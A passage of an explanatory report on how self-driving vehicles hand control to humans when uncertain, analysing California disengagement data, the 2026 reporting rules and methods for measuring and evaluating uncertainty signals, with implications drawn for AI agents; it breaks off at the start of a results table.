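# Uncertainty-triggered handover to humans: what the data from self-driving vehicles shows, and what follows for AI agents

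## How an automated system hands control to a human

A handover is any transfer of a decision or of control from an automated system to a human, whoever starts it. In an uncertainty-triggered handover, the system calls a human when its own measured uncertainty passes a set threshold. Self-driving vehicles rely on several kinds of handover, and developers can build the uncertainty-triggered kind into AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. This design is useful only if measured uncertainty passes the threshold in situations that require a human and stays below it otherwise.

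The harm done by a badly timed or missing handover request depends on what the human is doing at that moment. Road vehicles offer three quite different cases.

### Who drives and who watches

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an international association of engineers. The taxonomy divides driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a system that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). Handovers matter most at Levels 2, 3 and 4.

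At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and corrects the system when necessary. The system recognises only some of the objects and events around it, so the driver cannot rely on an alert. Such systems can look more capable than the label suggests. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, describes a Mercedes system that can drive through a city from starting point to destination, but only while the driver supervises it with hands on the wheel. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems also leaves responsibility with the driver.

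A company that is developing a driverless car often puts a trained safety driver behind the wheel, and this person's work closely resembles that of a Level 2 driver. SAE International nevertheless treats a level as a statement of what the manufacturer intends, which no test can measure, so a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 with a safety driver on board. Its test data comes from supervised driving, even though the design needs no supervisor.

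At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within set conditions. The person in the driving seat may look away but must respond to a takeover request, which is a signal to resume driving. SAE International compares this to hearing a telephone ring without having been watching it. After the request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. The vehicle may also have a backup function that brings it to a controlled stop in its lane if the driver still does nothing.

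Few people have used a Level 3 car. *Autonomous Driving*, from the German technology site heise, reports that drivers in Germany may watch a film or read a book in slow traffic while a Level 3 system is running. It also reports that BMW is dropping the option from its revised 7 Series, after Mercedes backed away from it in the S-Class. By contrast, Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce a system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ that lets drivers take their eyes off the road (Walford 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

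At Level 4 the system must keep the vehicle safe without any human. When it cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. A driverless taxi may still contact a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives it information or advice so that the trip can go on. The assistant does not steer or brake. SAE International gives the example of a car that meets unannounced roadworks: the assistant supplies a new path around them and the car drives that path itself. (A person who steers or brakes from a distance is a remote driver, which is a separate role.)

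The takeover request is therefore part of what makes a Level 3 system safe, whereas a Level 4 system has to be safe whether or not anyone answers a call for help. Remote assistance at Level 4 is, by definition, meant to keep the trip going.

The levels also differ in what happens when the system fails to request a takeover. An attentive Level 2 driver can see the hazard and brake without an alert. A Level 3 driver who is reading a book will probably notice a burst tyre, as SAE International expects, but has no reason to notice that the software has mistaken one object for another. An empty Level 4 taxi has no driver, so only the system's own crash avoidance can prevent a collision after such a mistake.

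### What starts a handover

A detected fault can start a handover at any level of automation. If a radar sensor fails in a Level 3 car, the system issues a takeover request and slows down while the driver gets ready. A diagnostic check on the sensor is enough to trigger the request, so the software doesn't need to estimate its own confidence.

A rule can also trigger a handover. Engineers define an operating area for each system, which covers geography, road types, weather, speed and time of day. A feature built for traffic jams on motorways has to return control when the jam clears, even if the software is driving well at that moment.

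A car can also hand over control because the software's estimate of its own reliability has fallen too low, even though the sensors work and the car is inside its permitted area. This can happen when the software cannot identify an object ahead. A rule that calls a human because of this measured uncertainty is an uncertainty trigger.

Finally, a human can step in without being asked. For example, a Level 2 driver brakes because the car is following too closely, or a safety driver takes the wheel because the car is drifting towards a cyclist. A Level 3 system has to give up control when the driver wants it. A Level 4 system may delay the transfer, for example in the middle of a tight bend. In a car without a steering wheel, a passenger may only be able to demand a stop.

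Of these four origins, only measured uncertainty tests the idea behind an uncertainty trigger, but SAE International's standard vocabulary does not include it. SAE recognises two occasions when a human or the system must take over the driving task or bring the car to a safe stop: a system failure and an exit from the operating area. Its definition of remote assistance is looser. It refers to a situation that the system "cannot manage" but does not specify how the system should recognise one, so a vehicle could fit all of these definitions without computing an uncertainty.

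The origins are also less distinct than the list suggests. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 motorway system is designed to operate only where lane lines are clearly visible. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues by using its map, its other sensors and the car in front, but it issues a takeover request when they later fade for longer. Formally, a rule triggered that handover, but in the software the trigger may well have been the lane detector's confidence, and an outside observer could not tell.

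In most public records, readers must infer from the circumstances whether uncertainty triggered a handover. California's test rules, for example, define a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode because of a detected failure or because safety required a human to take over. That definition does not distinguish handovers triggered by measured uncertainty, and companies almost never publish the uncertainty value at the moment of a handover.

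### Two kinds of uncertainty

Model uncertainty is an estimate of how likely a model's output is to be wrong. The simplest way to compute it is one minus the probability that a neural network assigns to its top answer. Part of the uncertainty comes from noise in the scene or the sensors (aleatoric uncertainty), and part from gaps in the model's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives driving examples of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A distant object that returns only a few laser reflections should produce high aleatoric uncertainty, and so should a camera image taken at night. An object of a type missing from the training data should produce high epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, because the model can learn about the unfamiliar object from a larger training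 set, but the distant object will still return only a few laser reflections.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) acknowledges that the two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to tell apart, but does not consider it crucial to do so, because engineers can feed both into a single estimate of risk. That is reasonable for estimating risk, but the distinction probably matters more for a handover, because it affects whether a human can help. A remote assistant looking at a dark, grainy scene through the same cameras may not be able to make out any more than the software can, whereas many objects that are new to a model are familiar to any adult. This follows from the definitions rather than from an experiment.

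Neither kind of uncertainty is the same as danger. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), Aravantinos and Schlicht complained that researchers kept citing safety as the reason to estimate uncertainty without explaining how the estimates would make a system safer. They borrow their own answer from how engineers handle random hardware faults. A fault is either present or absent, so a continuous uncertainty score is useful only as a fault detector. Engineers can choose a threshold, run the system on test cases, and count how many faults the detector caught and how many it missed. They then don't need to determine a network's "true" uncertainty, for which no reference value exists.

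This approach requires someone to decide first what counts as a fault. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that broad categories are too coarse, because safety requirements typically separate faults by their impact. A missed pedestrian would count separately from a missed bicycle, and a pedestrian mistaken for a car separately from a car mistaken for a pedestrian. Aravantinos and Schlicht also distinguish detecting a fault from reacting to it. Possible reactions include calling a human and relying on a second component, such as a different sensor.

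### False alarms and missed hazards

Counting the faults that a handover trigger catches and misses measures only its sensitivity. Each call takes up a person's attention, so an evaluation must also count unnecessary calls. Every situation falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it needed a human and whether the system called one. A situation needs a human if the system would not have handled it safely alone.

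A false alarm occurs when the system calls for a human in a situation it would have handled safely alone. A missed hazard occurs when the system does not call for a human in a situation that needed one. The other two outcomes are a correct call and a correct continuation.

An object in the road can produce all four. Suppose a driverless car on a city street approaches what looks like a bag. It may be empty and safe to drive over, or it may be a full sack of cement.

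| | The system calls a human | The system does not call |
|---|---|---|
| **A human is needed** | Correct call: the object is a sack of cement that the car would otherwise have hit. Uncertainty is high, the car stops, and a remote assistant gives it a path around the sack. | Missed hazard: the object is a sack of cement, but the software classes it as an empty bag with high confidence. The car drives into it. |
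| **No human is needed** | False alarm: the bag is empty and the car would have passed over it safely. Uncertainty is high anyway, and the car stops and waits for an answer. | Correct continuation: the bag is empty, the software classes it correctly, and the car drives on. |

An uncertainty trigger works poorly when the software misses a hazard, because the software's confidence is high even though it is wrong. Lowering the threshold would not help much then. Aravantinos and Schlicht note that ordinary classifier training encourages overconfidence, since every training label assigns all the probability to a single class.

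Real events are harder to sort into these cells than the table suggests. The scene is a variation on an example from SAE International, in which a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The call was not necessarily a false alarm just because the bag was harmless. It was unnecessary if the car would soon have steered around the bag by itself, but necessary if the car would have stood in a live traffic lane until someone came to fetch it. Classifying the call therefore requires knowing what the car would have done without an answer, which a log of calls does not contain.

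The same difficulty arose in a real case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account. An empty driverless taxi run by Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

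The wording of the question suggests that the software was uncertain about what it had detected, although the NTSB gives no uncertainty value. The car did call a human, so this was not a missed hazard. Whether the call was correct depends on what the car would have done without a reply. If it would have moved off too early, the call was correct but the human's answer was wrong. If it would have waited until the bus retracted its arms, the call was a false alarm, and the human's answer turned a lawful stop into a violation. The table covers only the decision to call, so a trigger can score well on it even when the handover as a whole fails.

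The same caution applies to events in which the car's behaviour is known but its calls for human help are not. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 after some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car could enter a closed lane because it missed the hazard and contacted no one, which would call for a better trigger for requesting help. It could also end up there after stopping, requesting help and receiving bad advice, in which case the remedy would be better answers from the people it contacts.

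## Reading the public disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving vehicles on its public roads to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Each entry records whether the system or a human ended the automated driving. The reports show what kinds of problems make safety drivers take over without a request from the system, and for one early fleet they give a rough idea of how often those problems would have ended in a crash. However, they cannot be used to measure how well the software requests help by counting system-started disengagements as successes and human-started ones as misses.

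### What each entry records

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required every company with a testing permit to file a report by January 1, covering the twelve months to the end of November. The rule covered detected failures and takeovers for safety. For cars without a driver, it also covered any deactivation needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

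California DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), has one row for each disengagement. The company enters the date, the vehicle, whether it can operate without a driver and whether a driver was present. The company also enters who or what initiated the disengagement (the automated system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and the type of location, such as a street or a freeway. In the last column, it describes the facts that caused the disengagement, which the rule required in language that a non-technical person could follow. A separate table lists the miles that each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month.

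The form has no field for an uncertainty score, whether the car alerted the driver first, or what would have happened without the handover. A company could include these details in the free text, but it wasn't required to.

The initiator column therefore records only who acted first. If a safety driver brakes half a second before the software would have issued a takeover request, the company enters "test driver", just as it would if the software had detected no problem. The monthly mileage gives the distance driven but doesn't describe the situations in which the car continued by itself, so nobody can work out from it how often the software was uncertain but handled the situation without help.

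### Miles per disengagement

Journalists usually use these files to report how far a company's cars drove per disengagement. The newest files cover December 2024 to November 2025, when test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The total varies widely from year to year. It was 4,498,066 miles a year earlier, about 553,000 of them without a driver, and more than 9 million the year before that, according to the Escalon Times' *Test miles logged by autonomous vehicle permit holders*.

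The DMV's announcement does not give a total for disengagements. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that campaigns against the industry on liability, published counts for three companies from the DMV's data in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go…*.

| Company, 2025 reports | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
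| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro had averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in the previous year, with 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles. Consumer Watchdog reads the fall to 646 as evidence that the technology is unproven. That may be right, but Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid for San Francisco, and a new vehicle, harder streets or more cautious safety drivers would each also have lowered the figure. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the mileage and disengagement counts alone.

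The California DMV says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". An earlier DMV notice, from around the start of 2019, also cautioned against drawing broad conclusions about what the technology could do.

Even comparing one company's figures across years is risky. Waymo reported about 11,000 miles per disengagement for 2018, and *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives 29,945 for 2020. By 2025 the figure had fallen to 19,234, although Waymo was by then carrying passengers in cars with no driver. The most likely explanation is that the mix of reported miles changed. Companies do not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service, so as routine driving moves into service, the test fleet is left with new or difficult driving. A 2024 bill in the state legislature (text on LegiScan)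 would have extended quarterly reporting to deployed cars, but the requirement remained limited to testing.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a disengagement rate depends on both the system and the test conditions. Companies choose their own routes and vehicles, and the reports exclude testing on private roads, in simulation or in other states.

Each company also had its own definition of a reportable takeover, according to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation. Waymo, for example, simulates what would have happened without the driver and leaves out events in which nothing bad would have followed. A company with identical software that reports every precautionary takeover will look far worse. Safety drivers are typically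 told to disengage at any doubt, but according to Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports*, what counts as a doubt varies by driver and company.

### Sorting the events

Individual disengagements are more informative than the rates. Reading about them requires the DMV's data files, which the DMV takes down after about two years and then sends out only on request. For older years, readers can use the archive that Tan (2022) published as *04 CA DMV Mileage and Disengagement Reports*.

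The first step is to separate the events by whether the system or the driver initiated them, since a system's request for handover and a driver's unprompted takeover are evidence about different things. The second is to classify the free-text descriptions by cause. Most researchers use some version of the stages of driving software (locating the car, perceiving objects, predicting how they will move, planning a path and following it), plus a category for hardware and software faults.

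The next step is to discard planned tests and entries with no usable cause. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* notes that engineers sometimes disengage on purpose to validate a system. These planned tests meet neither half of California's definition of a disengagement, but they still appear in the files.

The remaining entries can then be matched against the four outcomes of a handover decision: correct call, false alarm, missed hazard and correct continuation. The matching below is an inference from the definitions, because no company labels its entries this way.

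| Who started it | Cause in the entry | What it suggests about an uncertainty trigger |
|---|---|---|
| System | Hardware, communication or software fault | Little: a diagnostic check is enough to start this handover |
| System | The car reached the edge of its operating area | Little: a fixed rule is enough |
| System | Perception, prediction or planning problem | Possibly a call made on uncertainty, either correct or a false alarm |
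| Human | Perception, prediction or planning problem | Possibly a missed hazard, if the car would not have coped |
| Human | Precaution, or "operator takeover" with no further detail | Too little to classify |

These reports record only disengagements, so they omit the times a car correctly kept driving. They also omit hazards that both the software and the driver missed. If such a hazard leads to a collision, the collision goes in a separate report.

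The useful entries are those that describe perception, prediction or planning problems. Their free text isn't enough to determine whether the car would have handled the situation safely alone, but a company can try to find out by replaying the event in simulation without the driver's intervention.

### Google's first report, worked through

The first report from Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, is unusually helpful because it separates failures the software detected from takeovers the driver chose, and includes a replay analysis of the takeovers. According to Automotive Fleet's *Google's Self-Driving Software Still Learning* (2016), Google's cars drove 424,331 miles in autonomous mode on public roads between September 24, 2014 and November 30, 2015. The software detected a failure and handed control to the driver 272 times. Test drivers took over for safety on their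 own judgement another 69 times. Google's engineers concluded that 13 of those 69 events would probably have ended in a crash if the driver had not acted.

It is easy to turn these counts into a share of problems that the system flagged. If all 341 events needed a human, the system flagged

272 / (272 + 69) = 80%.

If the only takeovers that mattered were the 13 that would probably have ended in a crash, it flagged

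272 / (272 + 13) = 95%.

A detection rate is the share of situations needing a human in which the system called for one. Neither figure is a detection rate, because both calculations assume that all 272 system-initiated events needed a human, and Google published a crash estimate only for the drivers' takeovers.

There is good reason to doubt the assumption. Google said that it set its disengagement thresholds conservatively and was not trying to minimise disengagements, because each one produced data. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton explains why many disengagements are harmless. Modern software constantly checks itself, and when a check fails, other code usually deals with the problem, but during testing the team prefers to hand over to the human driver anyway.

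The result depends heavily on how many of the 272 were real. If *n* of them were, and the 13 probable crashes still count as the misses, the share is *n* / (*n* + 13). That gives the 95% above if all 272 were real, 68% if one in ten was (*n* of about 27), 50% if only 13 were, and zero if none were. The published counts are compatible with any of these.

A second problem is that the denominator includes only problems that somebody noticed. If a car misread a situation, the driver did not react and the car avoided a collision only by luck, the event is in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Including such events would lower the share.

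The third problem matters most for an uncertainty trigger. According to Google, the main causes of the 272 handovers were lost communication between the primary and backup computers (from a broken wire, for instance), odd readings from the position and acceleration sensors, and anomalies in the monitoring of steering and braking. This report calls these detected faults. They show that the car could detect problems with its equipment, but they are very little evidence of whether it could detect when it had misunderstood the road. A high score for detecting equipment faults should therefore not be averaged with an unknown score for detecting misread traffic.

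The 69 takeovers are more relevant to the question. In none of them had the software handed over before the driver acted, so they are candidates for missed hazards, at a rate of one in about 6,150 miles. The rate for the 13 probable crashes is one in about 32,600 miles. All 13 happened early in the period, and Google reported none in more than 230,000 miles between April and November 2015. That is a real improvement, although the true rate over those miles could still have been as high as one in about 77,000 miles (at 95% confidence, if events occur independently at a constant rate).

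The replay result also needs careful reading, because Templeton's article for Robohub lists several things it can reveal. The driver may have been overcautious, or may have been rescuing the car from another road user's mistake. The car may have been about to do something undesirable but not dangerous, or something dangerous that would have harmed nobody that day, such as weaving out of its lane when no one was alongside. Only in the most serious case would there have been contact, which can mean anything from a scrape to a death.

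Google's count of 13 covers only that last outcome. Under the definition of a missed hazard used here, a car that was about to drift across an empty lane also needed a human, even though nothing happened in the simulation. So the number of missed hazards among the 69 reported takeovers is probably between 13 and 69. A replay also depends on assumptions about how other road users would have moved, and the company that built the car makes those assumptions.

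Waymo's later reports leave out harmless takeovers, which makes their counts a better measure of safety problems. But they also lack the information that made the first report so useful, because outside readers can no longer see how many takeovers were filtered out or compare the drivers' judgement with the replay. In the first report, drivers intervened about five times for every crash they probably prevented. Because safety drivers take over so readily, counting every intervention as a miss by the system would considerably overstate its misses.

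### Who took over, and why

Researchers have studied California's disengagement reports since at least 2018. That year, Favarò, Eurich and Nader published on the triggers of disengagements and the limitations of the regulation, and Banerjee and colleagues analysed more than a million miles of field data. Later studies covered far more disengagements, and humans initiated most of them.

Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), whose work Khan and colleagues summarise, started with all 159,840 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2018. They removed planned tests, events in parking facilities, events outside the operating area, and entries whose cause or initiator the company could not determine. They also removed about 147,000 entries from two companies that had described every human-initiated event as "operator takeover" and given causes only for events the system initiated. That left 5,731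 events, under 4% of the original data. Human drivers had initiated 75% of them.

Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, examined 39,273 disengagements, nearly all from 2019 to 2022, and found that test drivers initiated 77% of them. Khan and colleagues found that the share was 89% in 2022 and 84% in 2023.

| Reports | Events | Share started by the system |
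|---|---|---|
| Google's first report, 2014–2015 | 341 | 80% |
| Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2014–2018, after exclusions | 5,731 | about 25% |
| Kohanpour and colleagues, mainly 2019–2022 | 39,273 | 23% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2022 | 8,216 | 11% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2023 | 6,582 | 17% |

(For 2023, Khan and colleagues give a total of 6,562, but their counts by initiator add up to 6,582. For 2022, Kohanpour and colleagues count 8,303 events where Khan and colleagues count 8,216. Neither difference changes the picture.)

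The change in the table after 2015 is more simply explained by a shift in which companies dominate the data than by driving software becoming much worse at recognising its own limits. Apple alone filed 73% of the entries for 2022 and 49% of those for 2023. Three companies, Toyota Research Institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz, account for 61% of the events in Kohanpour and colleagues' sample. The pooled share mostly reflects how cautious a few companies told their drivers to be and how many of the resulting disengagements they reported. Khan and colleagues say that in many of the human-initiated cases the driver was simply being careful.

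Khan and colleagues found only 542 distinct free-text descriptions across the nearly 15,000 entries for 2022 and 2023, evidently because companies reuse stock phrases. Bosch, a newcomer, supplied 137 of the 304 distinct descriptions in the 2023 files.

This affects every ranking of causes. In the sample that Boggs, Arvin and Khattak kept, planning problems led with 35%, ahead of hardware and software faults (26%) and perception (21%). For Kohanpour and colleagues, the largest class, at 39%, is "operator takeover", which restates who acted but gives no cause. Khan and colleagues put prediction first with 24%, followed by planning with 21%, while perception and system faults accounted for 17% each. Between their two years of data, 2022 and 2023, planning fell from 30% of the entries to 9%, and system faults rose from 11% to 24%. They attribute such shifts to companies joining or leaving and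 to changes in the software, in where the cars drove and in how companies worded their descriptions.

Khan and colleagues also summarise a study of more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports that separated faults from functional insufficiencies, a distinction more useful for judging a trigger than any of these rankings. A fault means that something broke, while an insufficiency means that everything worked as built but the design or its performance was not good enough for the situation, for example when the software misses an object or predicts the wrong path for another car. Insufficiencies accounted for 69% of the disengagements and faults for 14%, and the cause was unclear in 9%. In the remaining 8%, the system correctly disengaged by itself and no hazardous situation followed.

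A diagnostic check would therefore miss the typical reported problem, because no component has failed. To call for help in these situations, software has to recognise that its own interpretation or plan may be wrong, which is what an uncertainty trigger is supposed to do. The 2021 figures show that self-diagnosis alone would leave most of the reported problems to the driver, but they do not show whether an uncertainty trigger would have worked.

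About 50% of the insufficiencies concerned the car's model of the world, such as missed objects, objects that weren't there and wrong predictions. Another 43% concerned the motion plan. An object detector's uncertainty might rise in some of the first cases, but there is no particular reason to expect it to rise when the car detects everything correctly and then plans a bad manoeuvre. A handover trigger based only on perception would therefore probably miss many of the planning problems.

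### The rules that replaced the reports in 2026

The files published in February 2026 are probably the last to cover a full year. On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted new regulations, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They replace disengagement reporting with several narrower measures.

The new rules took effect in stages. According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies had to file the new collision reports from the day the rules were adopted. Since July 1, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car commits a traffic violation. Monthly reporting began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. The reports a company has to file depend on its permit.

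| Permit | Reports besides collisions, mileage and notices of noncompliance | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | System failures, hard braking | Monthly |
| Testing without a driver | Immobilisations, hard braking | Monthly |
| Deployment | System failures (Level 3), immobilisations (Levels 4 and 5) | Quarterly |

A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies report one only when a human takes over in response. An immobilisation is, broadly, when a driverless car has stopped and needs people to get it moving again. In the version that California DMV described in February 2026, hard braking means that the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), on a road with a speed limit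 of 35 miles per hour or more.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that companies had asked for the change to avoid reporting routine deactivations. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary ones, but the rule's text covered only deactivations involving a detected failure or a safety need. This difference helps explain why the companies never agreed on what to count.

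The new rules help anyone judging handovers. Deployed vehicles now produce data, including privately owned Level 3 cars. When manufacturers receive notice that a system failure in one of these privately owned cars led the driver to take over, they must report it, though without the date or location. Hard braking is measured, so the data does not depend on how nervous a safety driver was or how a company defines a disengagement. It may also reveal situations that the software recognised late and in which no human took over. Reports of stopped driverless cars could eventually show where the car could not continue alone.

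The main loss is that a driver's judgement is no longer enough to require a report. Under the old rule, if a safety driver took over because the software had confidently misread a junction, the company reported it, however vaguely. Under the new rule, the company reports it only if it decides the misreading was a "malfunction or degradation". If companies take that phrase to mean that something broke, the reports will include events like the 14% that were faults in 2021 and omit events like the 69% that were insufficiencies. Companies could also read it more broadly, and the first months of data will show which reading they have adopted. Neither the old form nor the new measures include the system's uncertainty.

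Missed hazards in driverless service also remain hard to see. In 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's taxis from state freeways after some of them had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Companies do not report hard braking for deployed cars. If a deployed taxi enters a closed lane and drives out again without colliding or becoming immobilised, the event appears in the routine reports only if a police officer sees it and issues a notice. The DMV can now request information about particular incidents, but only once it has heard of them.

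## Testing an uncertainty signal against recorded failures and takeovers

Companies do not publish their cars' uncertainty scores, so outside researchers have to compute their own and check whether they rise before recorded failures. In a simulator, disagreement among a group of neural networks predicted most failures one to three seconds ahead. A similar score predicted disengagements of BMW's test cars only somewhat better than guessing, while models trained on earlier disengagements did much better. However, the BMW score came from substitute networks, not the software driving the cars, so the test doesn't show how well that software's own uncertainty would have predicted disengagements.

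### Computing the score

A neural network that has to choose between several answers assigns a probability to each. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads that probability:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of answer *i*, and the sum runs over all the answers. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. With two answers, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69. Calculating a single network's entropy takes little compute, but the entropy is low whenever the network assigns a high probability to a wrong answer.

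Other methods therefore collect several answers to the same input and measure how much they differ. Monte Carlo dropout gets these answers from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's neurons on each pass, and engineers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, the same camera image produces a slightly different answer each time, and the spread over, say, 32 passes serves as the measure of uncertainty.

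A deep ensemble gets its answers from several separate networks. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, built ensembles of 2 to 120 networks that shared a design and training images but started from different random values. If *N* networks each output a number *yₙ*, such as a steering angle, the ensemble's answer is their mean *μ* and its uncertainty is their variance:

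*σ*² = (1/*N*) Σ (*yₙ* − *μ*)²

If five networks propose steering angles of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 degrees, the mean is 4 and the variance is 0.4. If they propose 2, 3, 2, 3 and 10 degrees, the mean is still 4, but the variance is 9.2. The car would steer the same way in both cases, and only the variance shows that one network in the second case proposed a very different angle from the rest.

When the networks output probabilities, an ensemble can also help separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) average the networks' probabilities, take the entropy of that average, and subtract the average of the networks' individual entropies. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree.

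For example, suppose two networks predict whether a cyclist will ride straight on or turn. If both give each option 50%, the total entropy and each network's own entropy are 0.69, so the disagreement is zero and the scene itself is ambiguous. If one network gives 95% to riding straight on and the other gives 95% to turning, the average is still 50% each and the total is still 0.69. But each network's own entropy is only 0.20, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.49, which points to a gap in what the networks have learned.

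The same idea works for networks that plan a path directly from sensor data. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates many candidate paths for the same moment, each made of eight points a quarter of a second apart. It converts each path into a speed and uses the variance of those speeds as the uncertainty score. It leaves out the variance in direction, partly because the calculated direction depends on the speed.

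Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. SelfOracle, a tool that Grewal and colleagues used for comparison, does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder works well on images like those in its training set and badly on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction error indicates how unusual a scene is. SelfOracle takes no information from inside the driving network, so it has no direct way to detect a familiar scene that the network handles badly.

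Finally, developers can train a second model on the first one's past failures. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a network to drive from camera images, recorded where its output differed from the human driver's actions, and trained a second network to predict those differences. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis written in cooperation with BMW, applies this approach to disengagements.

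Training a second model on the driving system's recorded failures lets it learn from cases where the system was confident but failed. This requires many recorded failures, and the model can learn only from those that a person or an automated check detected. Its output is a predicted probability of failure, not the driving system's own uncertainty, but a developer can set a threshold on either.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

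To test an uncertainty score, researchers need recordings that mark the moment of each failure. They set a warning window, such as two to three seconds before the failure, and check whether the score passes a threshold within it.

Researchers should choose the threshold using normal driving, so that it does not depend on the failures they want to predict. Grewal and colleagues took the highest uncertainty score in each short window of normal driving and fitted a probability distribution to these maxima. This let them set a threshold that normal driving should exceed in only a small share of windows, and they tried shares from 5% down to 0.001%.

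A failure counts as a hit if the score passes the threshold in the warning window, and as a miss if it does not. A normal window in which the score passes the threshold is a false alarm. Three measures follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of failures that the score flagged: hits / (hits + misses).
- Precision is the share of warnings that were right: hits / (hits + false alarms).
- The false-alarm rate is the share of normal windows that set off a warning.

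If a test contains 100 failures and 1,000 normal windows, and the score flags 90 of the failures and 30 of the normal windows, recall is 90%, precision is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 3%. Precision would be much lower on the road at the same recall and false-alarm rate, because failures are far rarer there.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separate failures from normal driving would give 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing methods, but a developer has to pick one threshold, and two methods with the same AUC can perform quite differently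 at the chosen threshold.

All of these measures assume that every recorded failure needed a human and that no normal window did. That is reasonable in a simulator, where a failure can mean that the car left the road, but much less so when the "failures" are takeovers.

### Failures in a simulator

Grewal and colleagues ran their test in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. DAVE-2, a small neural network from the chip company Nvidia, steered the car using camera images. It only had to keep the car on a closed track at 30 miles per hour. It was trained on more than 32,000 images, all from sunny weather.

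The simulations contained 265 failures, all cases of the car leaving the track. One group of runs was in extreme conditions such as snow at night, and another was in milder rain, fog or snow. In the third, the weather was sunny but the researchers had introduced defects into the driving network. They compared dropout and ensembles with SelfOracle and ThirdEye, a tool that computes its score from maps of the image regions that most influenced the network.

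| Method (precision / recall, %) | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Defective networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
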